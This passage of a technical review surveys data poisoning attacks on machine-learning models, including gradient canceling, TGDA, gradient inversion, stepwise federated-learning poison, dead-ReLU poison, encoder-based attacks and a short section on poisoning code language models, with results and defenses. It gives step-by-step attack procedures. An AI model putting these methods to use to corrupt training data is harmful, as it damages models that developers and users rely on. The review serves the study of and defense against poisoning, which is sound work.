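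The earlier example with three training points shows the effect of scaling more precisely. The target (0, 2 ln 2) has a threshold of about 0.66, and with a budget of 0.52, GC did not bring the gradient to zero at any step size Lu and colleagues tried. When they divided the target by 1.1, its threshold fell to 0.51, and the gradient reached zero immediately without tuning.

### Imitating the models that TGDA produced

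GC differs from TGDA both in its algorithm and in the harmfulness of its targets. One experiment helps to separate the two. Lu and colleagues took the models that TGDA had produced with a 100% budget and used them as GC's targets:

| Victim | Drop at the target | Reported τ | GC at 3% | GC at 10% | GC at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8.97 | 2.33 | 2.66 | 3.39 | 5.53 |
| Fully connected | 5.49 | 0.95 | 1.39 | 1.55 | 4.99 |
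| Convolutional | 4.76 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 2.10 | 4.68 |

At 3%, GC did slightly less damage than TGDA itself, which had lowered accuracy by 2.79, 1.50 and 1.11 points. With GradPC targets, GC did four to nine times as much damage. Most of GC's advantage on MNIST therefore comes from aiming at a much worse model, and its simpler optimization matters mainly because it lets the attacker do that.

The logistic regression row also shows weaknesses in GC and the reported threshold. TGDA had reached this model with a 100% budget, so suitable poison of that size exists, at least approximately. With the same budget, GC failed to find it and achieved only 5.53 of the 8.97 points. GC needed a 233% budget to reach 8.35. The reported τ of 2.33 uses the formula for two classes and would have ruled the model out at 100%. The proved bound for ten classes is about 0.59, which is consistent with TGDA's success.

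Lu and colleagues suggest using GC in this way to check whether another attack uses more poison than it needs. The reported threshold for the convolutional network is 0.49, so about half of TGDA's poison might have been enough.

### Replacing images instead of adding them

An attacker with access to the victim's dataset could also delete clean images. Lu and colleagues replaced a random 3% of the MNIST images with poison. The accuracy drops rose from 22.97 to 23.10 points for logistic regression, from 6.10 to 6.35 for the fully connected network and from 9.55 to 9.62 for the convolutional one. Deleting the most useful images instead of random ones might increase the drops more. The increases were small, so replacement is unlikely to explain why the two CIFAR-10 reruns disagree with the original result.

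### Why damage starts far below the threshold

In simple problems, the threshold predicts success well. Lu and colleagues trained logistic regression on 200 noisy points that follow the logical OR function and chose targets that misclassify all of them. GC lowered accuracy from 100% to 0% only when the budget reached τ. The threshold predicted success less well on larger problems, which they attribute to GC converging less easily in higher dimensions. When they fixed the MNIST budget at 100% and chose targets with thresholds above it, the combined gradient leveled off well above zero, and the further τ exceeded the budget, the larger the remaining gradient was.

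Accuracy can drop sharply even when the gradient does not reach zero. For logistic regression on MNIST, holding the model at its target provably requires a poison budget of at least 29%. With a budget of 10%, GC still achieved 90% of the target's accuracy drop.

Part of the explanation is that poison too weak to hold the model at the target still pulls it in that direction, and even a partial move can do a lot of damage. At half the size limit used for the logistic regression target, GradPC lowers accuracy by 22.55 points, almost exactly as much as GC did with 3% poison.

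When there is too little poison to reach the original target, training may also settle near a less confident version of it, which needs less poison but makes many of the same mistakes. The results with halved targets support this explanation, because aiming directly at a less confident version did more damage.

### The random seed and the attacker's knowledge

Lu and colleagues used a single random seed for every retraining run, so their results do not show how much the drops in accuracy vary with the initialization. This variation matters for GC because the attack targets one particular weight vector, derived from one trained network, and a victim trained with another seed would normally reach different weights.

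Some of those other places are equivalent, because renumbering the units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the weight vector but not the function the network computes. If the poison makes the target stationary, it also makes every renumbered copy stationary. However, networks from different seeds differ in more than numbering, and GC's objective does not draw training toward the target from an arbitrary starting point. Pawelczyk and colleagues average their results over eight runs, which is some evidence that the attack does not depend on one lucky initialization.

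The attacker also needs the clean training data to compute g(μ). A large random sample might be nearly as good, since g(μ) is an average. The architecture is harder to do without, because both the target weights and the gradients are defined for one specific network. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are not always realistic. For targeted attacks, Xu and colleagues note that poison made on a surrogate model is much less effective.

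Quantizing the victim network, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory, can weaken poisoning attacks. *On the Robustness of Neural Networks Quantization against Data Poisoning Attacks* found that poison from existing attacks transferred poorly to quantized networks and often had little effect. Attacks designed for quantized networks did more damage, so the protection depends partly on the attacker not expecting quantization.

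## Poison built to imitate a malicious gradient

GC cancels the clean gradient at one final weight vector, and training still has to end up there. An attacker who can act during training could instead push the weights in a harmful direction at every step. This is easy in federated learning and other distributed training, where participants ("workers") send gradients to a central server, because a corrupt worker can send any numbers in place of a gradient. If the server takes a plain average, one corrupt worker can move the result anywhere.

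A data poisoner has less freedom than this "gradient attacker", because the poisoner supplies only examples and the victim calculates the gradients. For convex losses the difference hardly matters. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves for a form of federated learning that if a converging gradient attack can reach a target model, some fixed dataset can bring training as close to that model as the attacker wants. The theorem does not limit the size of the dataset, and it does not cover neural networks. Bouaziz and colleagues used a technique from privacy research to test whether poison can also match gradient attacks on neural networks.

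### Recovering an input from its gradient

Gradient inversion means searching for an input that would produce a given gradient. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, used it to show that workers who share gradients can give away their private training images, accurate to the pixel. *iDLG* (2020) sets out a short version for a single image:

1. The attacker works out the image's label from the signs in the last layer's gradient.
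2. The attacker starts with an image of random noise.
3. The attacker calculates the gradient that the network would produce on this image with that label.
4. The attacker changes the pixels to reduce the squared difference between this gradient and the observed one, then returns to step 3.

Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, made the search work on deeper, trained networks by comparing only the directions of the two gradients. They argue that a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the network already fits the image, while the direction carries information about its content. If g(x) is the gradient on the attacker's image and g* the observed one, the attacker minimizes

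$$1-\frac{\langle g(x),\,g^*\rangle}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g^*\|}+\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

where TV (total variation) penalizes abrupt changes between neighboring pixels, so that the result looks like a natural image.

In some networks, an attacker can compute the input directly from the gradient, without a search. If a fully connected unit receives the input *x*, and the loss changes at rate *c* as the unit's total input rises, the gradient is c·x for the unit's weights and *c* for its constant offset. Dividing the first by the second gives *x* exactly. With several images in a batch, the division works only at units that a single image activates. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recover those images first and subtract their contributions, which isolates further images at other units. If the first layer is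 fully connected, their attack recovers 94–100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images, but image networks rarely start with such a layer. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, study search-based attacks and consider reconstruction improbable for modern, performance-optimized networks, even from the gradient of a single image.

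A privacy attacker knows that a solution exists because a real image produced the gradient, whereas a poisoner starts with a malicious gradient that may not match any image. The poisoner can use any valid image with a similar gradient, rather than having to find a particular one. The choice is still narrow, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable numbers, while the gradient of the convolutional network that Bouaziz and colleagues attacked has about 1.6 million.

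### Turning a harmful update into images

The attacker in their experiments knows the current weights, the optimizer and the rule for combining gradients, but cannot see the clean batch on which the victim is about to train. The attacker instead holds a separate set of clean images from the same source. At every training step:

1. The attacker reads the victim's current weights and calculates gradients on the separate clean images, as an estimate of the victim's clean gradient.
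2. The attacker chooses a harmful gradient.
3. The attacker adjusts the pixels of the poisoned images until their average gradient comes as close as possible to serving the same purpose, clipping the pixels to the valid range after each adjustment.
4. The attacker adds the images to the batch, and the victim takes one training step on the mixture.

Bouaziz and colleagues tried three kinds of harmful gradient. "Gradient ascent" makes the combined gradient of clean and poisoned images point the opposite way from the clean one, so that the training step raises the loss. "Orthogonal gradient" puts the two at right angles, which should stall training. "Little is Enough", which other researchers designed to slip past defenses, shifts each entry of the average clean gradient by a multiple *z* of that entry's standard deviation σ across examples:

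$$g_{attack} = g_{clean} - z\,\sigma$$

The attacker picks the *z* that moves the combined gradient furthest.

As with GC, gradient length is a major obstacle for gradient ascent. If 1% of the training data is poisoned, the poison's average gradient has to be more than 99 times as long as the clean one to reverse it. A corrupt worker can scale up the gradient it sends, but a poisoner has to keep the pixels valid. Theory also suggests that poison should do less harm than arbitrary gradients. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) proves tighter limits on the harm from poisoned data, because the gradients of poisoned data still have to obey the smoothness of the loss function.

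### Random-level accuracy at a 1% share

Bouaziz and colleagues mainly attacked the 1.6-million-parameter network, which has two convolutional and three fully connected layers, training it on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs and running each setting four times. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and averaging, Little is Enough poison at a 1% share made three of the four runs diverge, although every poisoned image had valid pixels. They base their claim that 1% poison can reduce a network to random-level accuracy (10% on CIFAR-10) on this result. At the same share, gradient ascent and orthogonal gradient poison at most slowed training slightly.

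They describe the result as the first complete availability attack on a neural network through data poisoning. DeepConfuse had already reduced an MNIST network's accuracy to far below random guessing, but only by altering every training image. The new attack can work by poisoning only a small minority of images.

The attack failed against Adam, a widely used optimizer that rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients, so a few huge gradients cannot move the weights far. The table gives the best validation accuracy during training with Adam and averaging, with the epoch in brackets.

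| Poison share of each batch | Gradient ascent | Orthogonal gradient | Little is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.1% (4) | 67.1% (4) | 67.1% (4) |
| 1% | 66.4% (5) | 66.4% (5) | 66.3% (6) |
| 5% | 66.5% (7) | 65.3% (7) | 66.3% (7) |
| 10% | 63.6% (19) | 63.9% (14) | 65.7% (10) |
| 20% | 61.2% (34) | 62.5% (17) | 62.1% (22) |

Even at a 20% share of poison, the network lost no more than six points, though it took four to eight times as many epochs to reach its best accuracy. When the attacker sent the harmful gradients directly, all three kinds held accuracy at about 10% with only 1% of the contributions, so Adam does not protect against gradient attacks in general. The network survived the poison because the images could not reproduce those gradients well enough.

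MultiKrum, a rule that averages only the gradients closest to their neighbors, gave partial protection. Bouaziz and colleagues set it to tolerate 10% malicious contributions and trained with SGD. With a 5% share of poison, it let through less than 0.1% of two of the kinds but 91% of the third, Little is Enough, which cut accuracy drastically. At 20%, beyond its tolerance, it let through at least 85% of all three.

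The attack also weakened when the images had to stay close to real photographs. A victim can limit the damage by keeping the weights from the best epoch instead of the last one, because accuracy may rise for a while before it collapses. Small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, took more poison to damage than the convolutional network. When they were trained with Adam, high shares of gradient ascent or orthogonal gradient poison could still make them useless, while Little is Enough only slowed their training.

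### Stepwise and fixed poison

These results are not directly comparable with those of TGDA or GC, which fix their poison before the victim starts training. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, distinguish static attackers, who corrupt the dataset once, from dynamic attackers, who watch the model learn and adapt. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) had already found that adapting helps against models that learn from a stream of data. In its experiments, attacks designed for the stream did significantly better than an attacker who ignored it.

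A stepwise attacker has two advantages. First, the attacker can see the victim's current weights, and each poisoned image only has to work once, at those weights, while a fixed image has to work at whatever weights the victim has each time the image comes up. Second, the attacker can use many more different images, because the poison is replaced at every step. Even at a 1% share, over 50 epochs the victim would see about half as many different poisoned images as there are clean images in the training set, which would be a budget of about 50% in a fixed dataset.

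If the victim collected all of these images and retrained from scratch, there is no reason to expect the same collapse, because the new run would pass through different weights. Bouaziz and colleagues let the poisoner intervene as often as a gradient attacker can, so that the comparison would be fair. In the final version of their paper, they call this a worst-case threat model that is impractical for now, and leave attacks with fewer interventions to future work. This threat model would be most realistic for systems that keep learning from users, if an attacker could also see or estimate the weights.

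*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker who sees the weights and gradients at every training step but can change only labels. For a one-layer classifier, a formula gives the effect of each flip on the gradient, so the attacker can score every flip and make those that most oppose the clean gradient. This choice is provably the best for that step, but not necessarily for the whole run. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random flips.

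The attacker also gained more from having many examples to choose from than from flipping a larger fraction of a few. Against a two-layer network, the flips did almost as much damage as a true Little is Enough gradient attack, even when the server replaced the average with a median or discarded extreme values. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that those defenses miss the flips because unaltered images with valid labels produce gradients that do not stand out. They focused on the untargeted version, but the same method could push each step toward chosen target weights, as a stepwise counterpart to GC.

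### Poison designed to silence ReLU units

In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use gradient inversion to make fixed poison. They design their attacks to exploit a weakness of the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common network component that outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the total is negative for every training image, the unit always outputs zero and no gradient passes through it. Its weights then stop changing, so the "dead" unit may never recover.

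Their first attack changes only the order of the training images. From a pool of 5,000 MNIST images, the attacker repeatedly picks the one that training on would make the sum of a chosen layer's weights lowest. Lower weights tend to make the units' totals negative. The selected images go first, and the rest follow as usual. The table gives the test accuracy of a fully connected network.

| Images placed first | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 5 epochs |
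|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.96% | 95.45% | 95.93% |
| 20 | 93.02% | 94.77% | 95.39% |
| 50 | 92.73% | 94.20% | 95.67% |
| 75 | 91.95% | 93.77% | 95.27% |
| 100 | 92.06% | 93.82% | 95.04% |

The largest loss was 1.7 points, after the second epoch. All the networks kept learning and finished within a point of the clean one.

The other two attacks add new images. The attacker first puts a private copy of the network into a damaged state, either by training it on 75 ordered images or by rearranging its weights so that the negative weights concentrate along the same paths. The attacker calculates the gradient for one digit in that state and uses the method from Geiping and colleagues to synthesize images that reproduce it. The victim starts from its own initial weights and trains on the 60,000 clean images and 200 synthetic ones (0.33%), shuffled together. The attacker has no influence once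 training begins.

With poison from the ordered-image state, accuracy after one epoch was about 85% for most digits and about 80% for the digit 8, compared with 93% after clean training. After five epochs, accuracy was still only 86–88% for nine of the ten digits, compared with 96% for the clean network. Poison labeled 9 had almost no effect at any point. With poison from the rearranged weights, accuracy ended at around 87% for eight of the ten digits, while the networks poisoned with 6s or 9s mostly recovered.

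These are large losses for so little poison, but the evidence that dead units caused them is weak. Li and colleagues do not report how many units died. They also imitate the gradient for a digit at damaged weights, which the victim may never come near. Unlike the gradient in the attack by Bouaziz and colleagues, this one is not harmful in itself. Comparing the poison with 200 images synthesized from an undamaged network would show whether the damaged state matters, but they compare it only with clean training.

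A network could also score around 87% because it failed to learn just one digit, since each digit makes up about a tenth of the MNIST test set. This would explain why one network jumped from about 87% to about 95% in a single epoch. The accuracy for each digit could show whether this happened, but Li and colleagues give only the overall accuracy.

More poison did not do more lasting harm. With 200 poison images added for every digit, or 2,000 in total, accuracy returned to roughly the clean level within five epochs in both versions of the attack. Each result comes from a single run with one random seed. Some of the networks were still recovering when the experiment stopped, so the losses after five epochs cannot be compared with those of GC, which Lu and colleagues measured after full retraining.

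## Poisoning a classifier built on a pre-trained encoder

Most attacks on neural networks assume that the victim trains the whole network on the poisoned data. Many developers instead download a pre-trained encoder and train only a linear classifier on its output. The encoder is a network that turns an image into several hundred or thousand numbers, called features. Contrastive learning can train an encoder without labels, by rewarding similar features for two altered copies of one image and dissimilar features for different images.

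*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examines how much an attacker can damage a linear classifier built on a clean, fixed encoder. With 3% poison made of valid images, their best attack lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 6 to 7 points. When they inserted poisoned feature vectors directly instead of images, accuracy fell by 37 to 43 points.

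### A convex model behind a fixed network

Let z = f(x) be the features that the encoder f computes for image x. The linear classifier has a weight matrix W and predicts a vector of class probabilities p. If e_y is the vector with a 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere, the gradient for one example is

$$\nabla_W L = (p - e_y)\,z^{\top}$$

The loss is convex in the classifier's weights W, so any weights at which the average gradient is zero are a global minimum. This removes a concern about gradient canceling (GC), that in a deep network it can make bad weights stationary without training ever reaching them. Convexity should also help TGDA, whose inverse Hessian is unreliable for deep networks. With 512 features and ten classes, the classifier has 5,130 parameters, so its Hessian takes up only about 105 megabytes.

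But the attacker can submit only images, and the encoder determines their features. Some feature vectors don't correspond to any image. For example, a ResNet's features are averages of ReLU outputs, so no image can produce a vector with negative entries. Other vectors may come only from images with pixel values outside the valid range. The loss is also still non-convex in the pixels, because they affect it through a deep network.

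Lu and colleagues give the attacker the clean training data, the encoder's weights and the training procedure. The attacker adds images, each made from a clean image and keeping its label, and the victim trains a new linear classifier on the mixture for 100 epochs. In *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, He, Zha and Katabi (2022) instead poisoned the encoder's own training data, which lowered accuracy on every downstream dataset they tested, although those datasets were clean.

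The main experiments use two setups. In "fine-tuning", a ResNet-18 encoder trains on the CIFAR-10 images without labels, and the linear classifier then trains on the same images with labels. The encoder's weights stay fixed while the classifier trains, although "fine-tuning" usually means training them further. In transfer learning, a ResNet-50 encoder trains on ImageNet, and the classifier trains on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy is 89.71% with fine-tuning and 93.03% with transfer learning.

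### Optimizing the images directly

TGDA needs little change, since the simulated victim trains only the linear classifier. For GC, the attacker uses GradPC to corrupt the classifier's weights into a bad target Ŵ, then adjusts the poisoned pixels as before. The poisoned data has to cancel only the classifier's gradient, whereas an attack on a whole ResNet-18 must cancel the gradient for about 11 million weights.

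Without limits on the pixels, GC at a 3% budget lowered accuracy by 29.54 points with fine-tuning and 39.35 with transfer. The poisoned images looked like noise, and their values were about 100 and 290 times as large as those of clean images. Lu and colleagues then clipped the pixels to the clean range and added a penalty, ½‖x − x′‖², on the distance between a poisoned image x and the clean image x′ it started from. This reduced the accuracy drops to 2.50 and 4.40 points.

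These constraints removed about nine tenths of GC's damage, compared with about half in the earlier MNIST experiments on whole models. Lu and colleagues conclude that a fixed encoder makes valid poison much harder to construct. The comparison is uneven, because the MNIST experiments only clipped the pixels and did not require the poison to resemble a clean image. GC also did almost no damage to a whole CIFAR-10 network when *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* reran the attack with valid pixels.

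### Computing features first and images second

Lu and colleagues suspected that the constrained problem was too hard to solve in one piece, so they separated the features from the images. If g is the clean gradient at the target and z stands for the poisoned features, the new objective is

$$\min_{x,\,z}\;\tfrac12\|g+\nabla_W L(z;\hat W)\|^2+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|f(x)-z\|^2+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|x-x'\|^2$$

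The first term makes the features harmful, the second makes the images produce those features, and the third keeps the images close to clean ones. After choosing the target, the attacker minimizes the first term alone by running GC on feature vectors. With a 3% budget, this lowered accuracy by 36.61 points with fine-tuning and 43.02 with transfer. Both drops were within half a point of those from overwriting the weights. Reaching the target's accuracy does not prove that training reached the target, because another classifier could have the same accuracy.

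The attacker must then find images with those features. "Decoder inversion" trains a second network, the decoder, to reconstruct images from the fixed encoder's features. A plain decoder reconstructed images poorly, perhaps because contrastive learning does not preserve fine detail. Lu and colleagues therefore added skip connections, which pass the outputs of the encoder's earlier layers straight to the decoder. The reconstructions became excellent, but those earlier outputs come from the clean image and largely determine the reconstruction, so the poisoned features hardly change it and the attack loses most of its strength.

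"Feature matching" optimizes the pixels instead:

1. For each poisoned feature vector z, the attacker finds the clean training image x′ with the closest features, copies it and takes its label.
2. The attacker moves the pixels a small step to reduce ‖f(x) − z‖².
3. The attacker pulls the image back toward x′ by setting x to (x + ηβx′)/(1 + ηβ), where η is the step size, and returns to step 2. The loop runs 2,000 times.

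With an initial step size of 0.1 and β = 0.25, each pull toward the clean image removes about 2.4% of the remaining difference from it. A smaller β allows the features to match more closely, but the image then looks less like the clean one.

Step 1 may weaken the attack because GC calculated z for a particular label. If the closest clean image has a different label, the gradient (p − e_y)zᵀ changes and no longer cancels the clean gradient as planned, even if the features match perfectly.

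The method adapts a targeted attack from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018). That attack gives a poisoned image the features of one chosen test image. In the paper's dog-versus-fish experiments with a fixed encoder, it lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. Matching features does not in itself cause general damage, so the availability attack depends on gradient canceling to choose harmful features to match.

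### Accuracy drops at a 3% budget

The table gives the drops in percentage points when Lu and colleagues added 1,500 poisoned examples to the 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 images.

| Attack | What the attacker inserts | Fine-tuning | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GC on features | Feature vectors without images | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| GC on pixels, unconstrained | Images with impossible pixel values | 29.54 | 39.35 |
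| TGDA, unconstrained | Noisy images | 4.28 | 5.19 |
| TGDA, constrained | Valid images | 2.19 | 3.32 |
| GC on pixels, constrained | Valid images | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Decoder inversion | Valid images | 4.22 | 5.11 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.25 | Valid images | 6.30 | 7.21 |

The transfer result for feature matching is much lower than the paper's main figure, an accuracy drop of 21.53 points. Of the 1,500 poisoned images behind that figure, 181 (12%) had values outside the normal range. When Lu and colleagues removed them, the drop shrank by about two thirds, to 7.21 points. Lowering β to 0.1 raised the drop to 33.45 points but produced 274 abnormal images, and removing those left a drop of only 6.65 points. With fine-tuning, the drop was 12.44 points at β = 0.1 and 14.37 points at β = 0.05, using images with values about 3 and 5.5 times as large as normal, respectively.

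Without constraints, TGDA did far less damage than GC, even though the victim is a convex model, the kind that best suits TGDA's mathematics. TGDA had also missed more damaging poison for logistic regression on MNIST. With constraints, the two attacks do almost equal damage on the fine-tuning task, where the difficulty of finding suitable images evidently limits both.

Lu and colleagues find the difficulty of feature matching surprising, since tiny changes to an image's pixels can greatly alter its features. One likely reason for the difficulty is that feature matching has to control 512 or 2,048 features at once, while fooling a classifier only requires moving the features across a single boundary.

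### Larger budgets

Adding more poison strengthened the attack, but only slightly until poison made up a large part of the training data. These accuracy drops are for valid images. For the ResNet-50 encoder, the paper reports transfer results for feature matching at larger budgets only with the abnormal images included, so the table omits those results.

| Attack | Task | 3% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
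| TGDA | Fine-tuning | 2.19 | 2.26 | 6.04 | 11.05 |
| GC on pixels | Fine-tuning | 2.50 | 2.66 | 9.41 | 14.38 |
| Decoder inversion | Fine-tuning | 4.22 | 5.10 | 11.06 | 17.46 |
| Feature matching | Fine-tuning | 6.30 | 7.38 | 13.56 | 20.54 |
| TGDA | Transfer | 3.32 | 3.59 | 7.78 | 13.06 |
| GC on pixels | Transfer | 4.40 | 5.59 | 13.51 | 16.98 |
| Decoder inversion | Transfer | 5.11 | 6.07 | 13.76 | 18.97 |

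When a vision transformer replaced the ResNet-50 encoder, feature matching without the abnormal images lowered accuracy by 6.33, 7.89, 15.04 and 19.27 points at the four budgets.

Feature vectors without images did nearly all their damage at 3%, and a budget of 100% added less than a point.

### Transfer and other encoders

Every attack did more damage with transfer than with fine-tuning at the same 3% budget. For feature matching with valid images, the difference was only 0.91 points, but the error rate roughly doubled with transfer, compared with a 61% increase with fine-tuning.

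Lu and colleagues suggest that a classifier is more vulnerable when its data differ from the encoder's. The experiment can't isolate that cause, because the transfer encoder is also larger, was trained with a different contrastive method and produces four times as many features. Its input images are also enlarged from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives the attacker 49 times as many pixels to adjust if the attacker optimizes the enlarged images.

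They repeated the transfer attack with other encoders and datasets. ViT is a vision transformer, and CLIP is a model trained on images paired with text. PatchCamelyon is a dataset of tissue images labeled by whether they show metastatic cancer. All accuracy drops are for a 3% poisoning budget, and those for feature matching exclude abnormal images.

| Encoder | Dataset | Clean accuracy | GC, valid images | Feature matching | GC on features |
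|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 4.40 | 7.21 | 43.02 |
| ViT-base | CIFAR-10 | 98.90% | 4.28 | 6.33 | 46.51 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 4.39 | 7.05 | 42.99 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 79.90% | 3.29 | 6.69 | 37.99 |
| ResNet-50 | PatchCamelyon | 79.12% | 11.03 | 15.33 | 50.00 |

Accuracy fell by a similar number of percentage points with each encoder, although the ViT classifier's error rose almost sevenfold, from 1.10% to 7.43%. Accuracy fell most on PatchCamelyon, with only 150 poisoned images. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that a drastic change of subject matter increases the risk, but the task also had only two classes and 5,000 clean training images, and attacks on other models had been stronger on small training sets.

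A better encoder might still offer some protection. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved for idealized data that a linear classifier can resist poison if the classes lie far apart and vary little, and the attacker can only insert points from a small range. They then trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from LeNet and from a ResNet-18 saved at different stages of training. The better the features separated the classes relative to their spread, the less the error rose under attack, with a correlation of −0.98. Their attacker inserted feature vectors directly but had to keep each feature within the range of the clean data. GC on features has no such limit, which may explain why the accurate ViT encoder gave no protection against it.

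### Altering all of the data

When Lu and colleagues instead added error-minimizing noise to every training image, accuracy with a fixed encoder fell by 7.55 points for fine-tuning and 7.88 points for transfer learning. The noise lowers accuracy by about 75 points in networks trained from random weights.

*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) examines which layers provide this resistance. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with added autoregressive noise, which an attacker can generate without a surrogate model. Accuracy was 13.91% after training from scratch and 12.41% when the last two of the network's four pre-trained blocks were frozen. When the first two blocks were frozen instead, accuracy was 79.27%, compared with 90.54% on clean images. They argue that pre-trained early layers respond to natural image content and filter out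 noise that does not resemble it.

An attacker can, however, design noise for pre-trained networks. In *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the victim starts from ImageNet weights and trains every layer. A ResNet-18 reached 84.10% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 and still reached 61.82% with error-minimizing noise. Computing that noise on a pre-trained surrogate lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 59.84%.

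The new attack, BAIT, creates one noise pattern per class. It alternates between training a surrogate on images that carry their own class's pattern and adjusting the patterns on mismatched images. For example, the attacker adds the "cat" pattern to a picture of a truck and changes the pattern until the surrogate predicts "cat". This makes the noise override what the surrogate has already learned about trucks. Accuracy fell to 14.40%, with no pixel changing by more than 8/255. BAIT alters the entire training set, so this result does not show how well it would work if most of the images were clean.

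### Small amounts of poison in other foundation models

*Train in Vain* (2026) reports that poisoning a much smaller share of the data can harm language models that write code. Its attack, FunPoison, alters training programs without changing what they do. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, the models solved clearly fewer programming problems than the baseline. For one model, StarCoderBase, poisoning 1% reduced performance to about its level before fine-tuning. This canceled the benefit of fine-tuning, which is a smaller harm than damaging the model's existing abilities.

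Some foundation models for tables keep their weights fixed and predict the labels of new rows from labeled rows given as context. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) gave two such models 2,000 rows of network traffic and relabeled some of the malicious rows as benign. At a 10% share, both models were still more than 99% accurate. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 remained at 98.9%, while TabICL fell to 88.2% on average and varied widely between trials. Filling up to 20% of the context with genuine, correctly labeled rows near the class boundary caused no systematic loss of accuracy. Neither attack optimized its rows against the model, so stronger poison may exist.

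## How the attacks fare against defenses

So far, this report has assumed that the victim trains on all the data it receives. A developer who suspects poison can discard suspicious examples, limit the effect of any one example during training, or repair the model afterward. Lu and colleagues tested TGDA in 2022 and GC in 2023 against several defenses, using only MNIST.

### Filters and augmentation

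Three of the defenses are filters, and one changes how training uses the images:

- Loss filtering removes the training points with the highest loss.
- Influence filtering uses gradients and the inverse Hessian to estimate how much each point affects the trained model, and removes the points with the largest effect.
- Sever computes the gradient of every training point, finds the direction in which these gradients vary most, and removes the points that lie furthest out along it.
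- MaxUp makes several randomly altered copies of each image and trains on the copy with the highest loss. It removes nothing.

At a 3% budget, each filter removed 3% of the training points, about as many as the attacker had added, so a perfect filter would have undone the attack. A real defender would not know the budget and would have to guess how many points to remove.

The table shows accuracy drops in percentage points at a 3% budget. "Clipped" means that the GC poison's pixel values were forced into the range of the clean data. A dash marks an untested combination.

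| Attack | Victim | No defense | Loss filter | Influence filter | MaxUp | Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pGAN | Logistic regression | 2.52 | 2.49 | – | – | – |
| pGAN | Fully connected | 1.09 | 1.07 | – | – | – |
| pGAN | Convolutional | 0.74 | 0.73 | – | – | – |
| TGDA | Logistic regression | 2.79 | 2.56 | 2.45 | 2.77 | 2.13 |
| TGDA | Fully connected | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 1.50 | 1.32 |
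| TGDA | Convolutional | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| GC | Logistic regression | 22.79 | – | 21.99 | 22.59 | 12.81 |
| GC | Fully connected | 6.10 | – | 5.59 | 6.08 | 3.22 |
| GC | Convolutional | 9.55 | – | 8.57 | 9.39 | 5.55 |
| GC, clipped | Logistic regression | 11.28 | – | 11.17 | 11.26 | 9.66 |
| GC, clipped | Fully connected | 3.25 | – | 3.16 | 3.24 | 2.26 |
| GC, clipped | Convolutional | 5.87 | – | 5.56 | 5.83 | 4.36 |

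The 22.79 in the table is probably a misprint for the 22.97 in the main results. Lu and colleagues calculated the benefit of each defense from 22.79, so using 22.97 would add 0.18 points to each.

Loss filtering changed TGDA's accuracy drops on the two networks by 0.01 or 0.02 points, about as much as TGDA's results vary from run to run. A loss check like the one Yang and colleagues proposed works best on mislabeled examples that the network has not yet trained on. Here the network has already trained on the poison, and TGDA keeps the original labels. Lu and colleagues found TGDA and pGAN about equally hard to filter by loss, even though pGAN penalizes unusual-looking images throughout training and TGDA only pretrains its generator to reproduce real ones.

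Influence filtering did little better. Influence estimates are unreliable for neural networks, but that cannot fully explain the result, because the filter also reduced GC's damage to logistic regression by less than a point. The filter scores training examples one at a time, so it may miss poison that works as a group. Removing one of 1,260 poisoned images hardly changes the model if the other 1,259 remain.

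MaxUp never reduced the accuracy drop from an attack by more than 0.2 points. It was designed partly against adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool an already trained model. Lu and colleagues suggest it fails here partly because a poisoner, unlike someone making adversarial examples, takes the victim's retraining into account.

Only Sever made a large difference. It removed 42–47% of the damage from unclipped GC poison, though only 12–24% of the damage from TGDA.

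### Why GC poison stands out to Sever

At the weights where training ends, the poison's gradients must roughly cancel those of the clean data. If the poison set is ε times the size of the clean set, its average gradient per image must be about 1/ε times as long. That is about 33 times as long at a 3% budget, 10 times at 10% and equally long at 100%. The poison gradients must also point, on average, in one direction, and Sever searches for such a direction.

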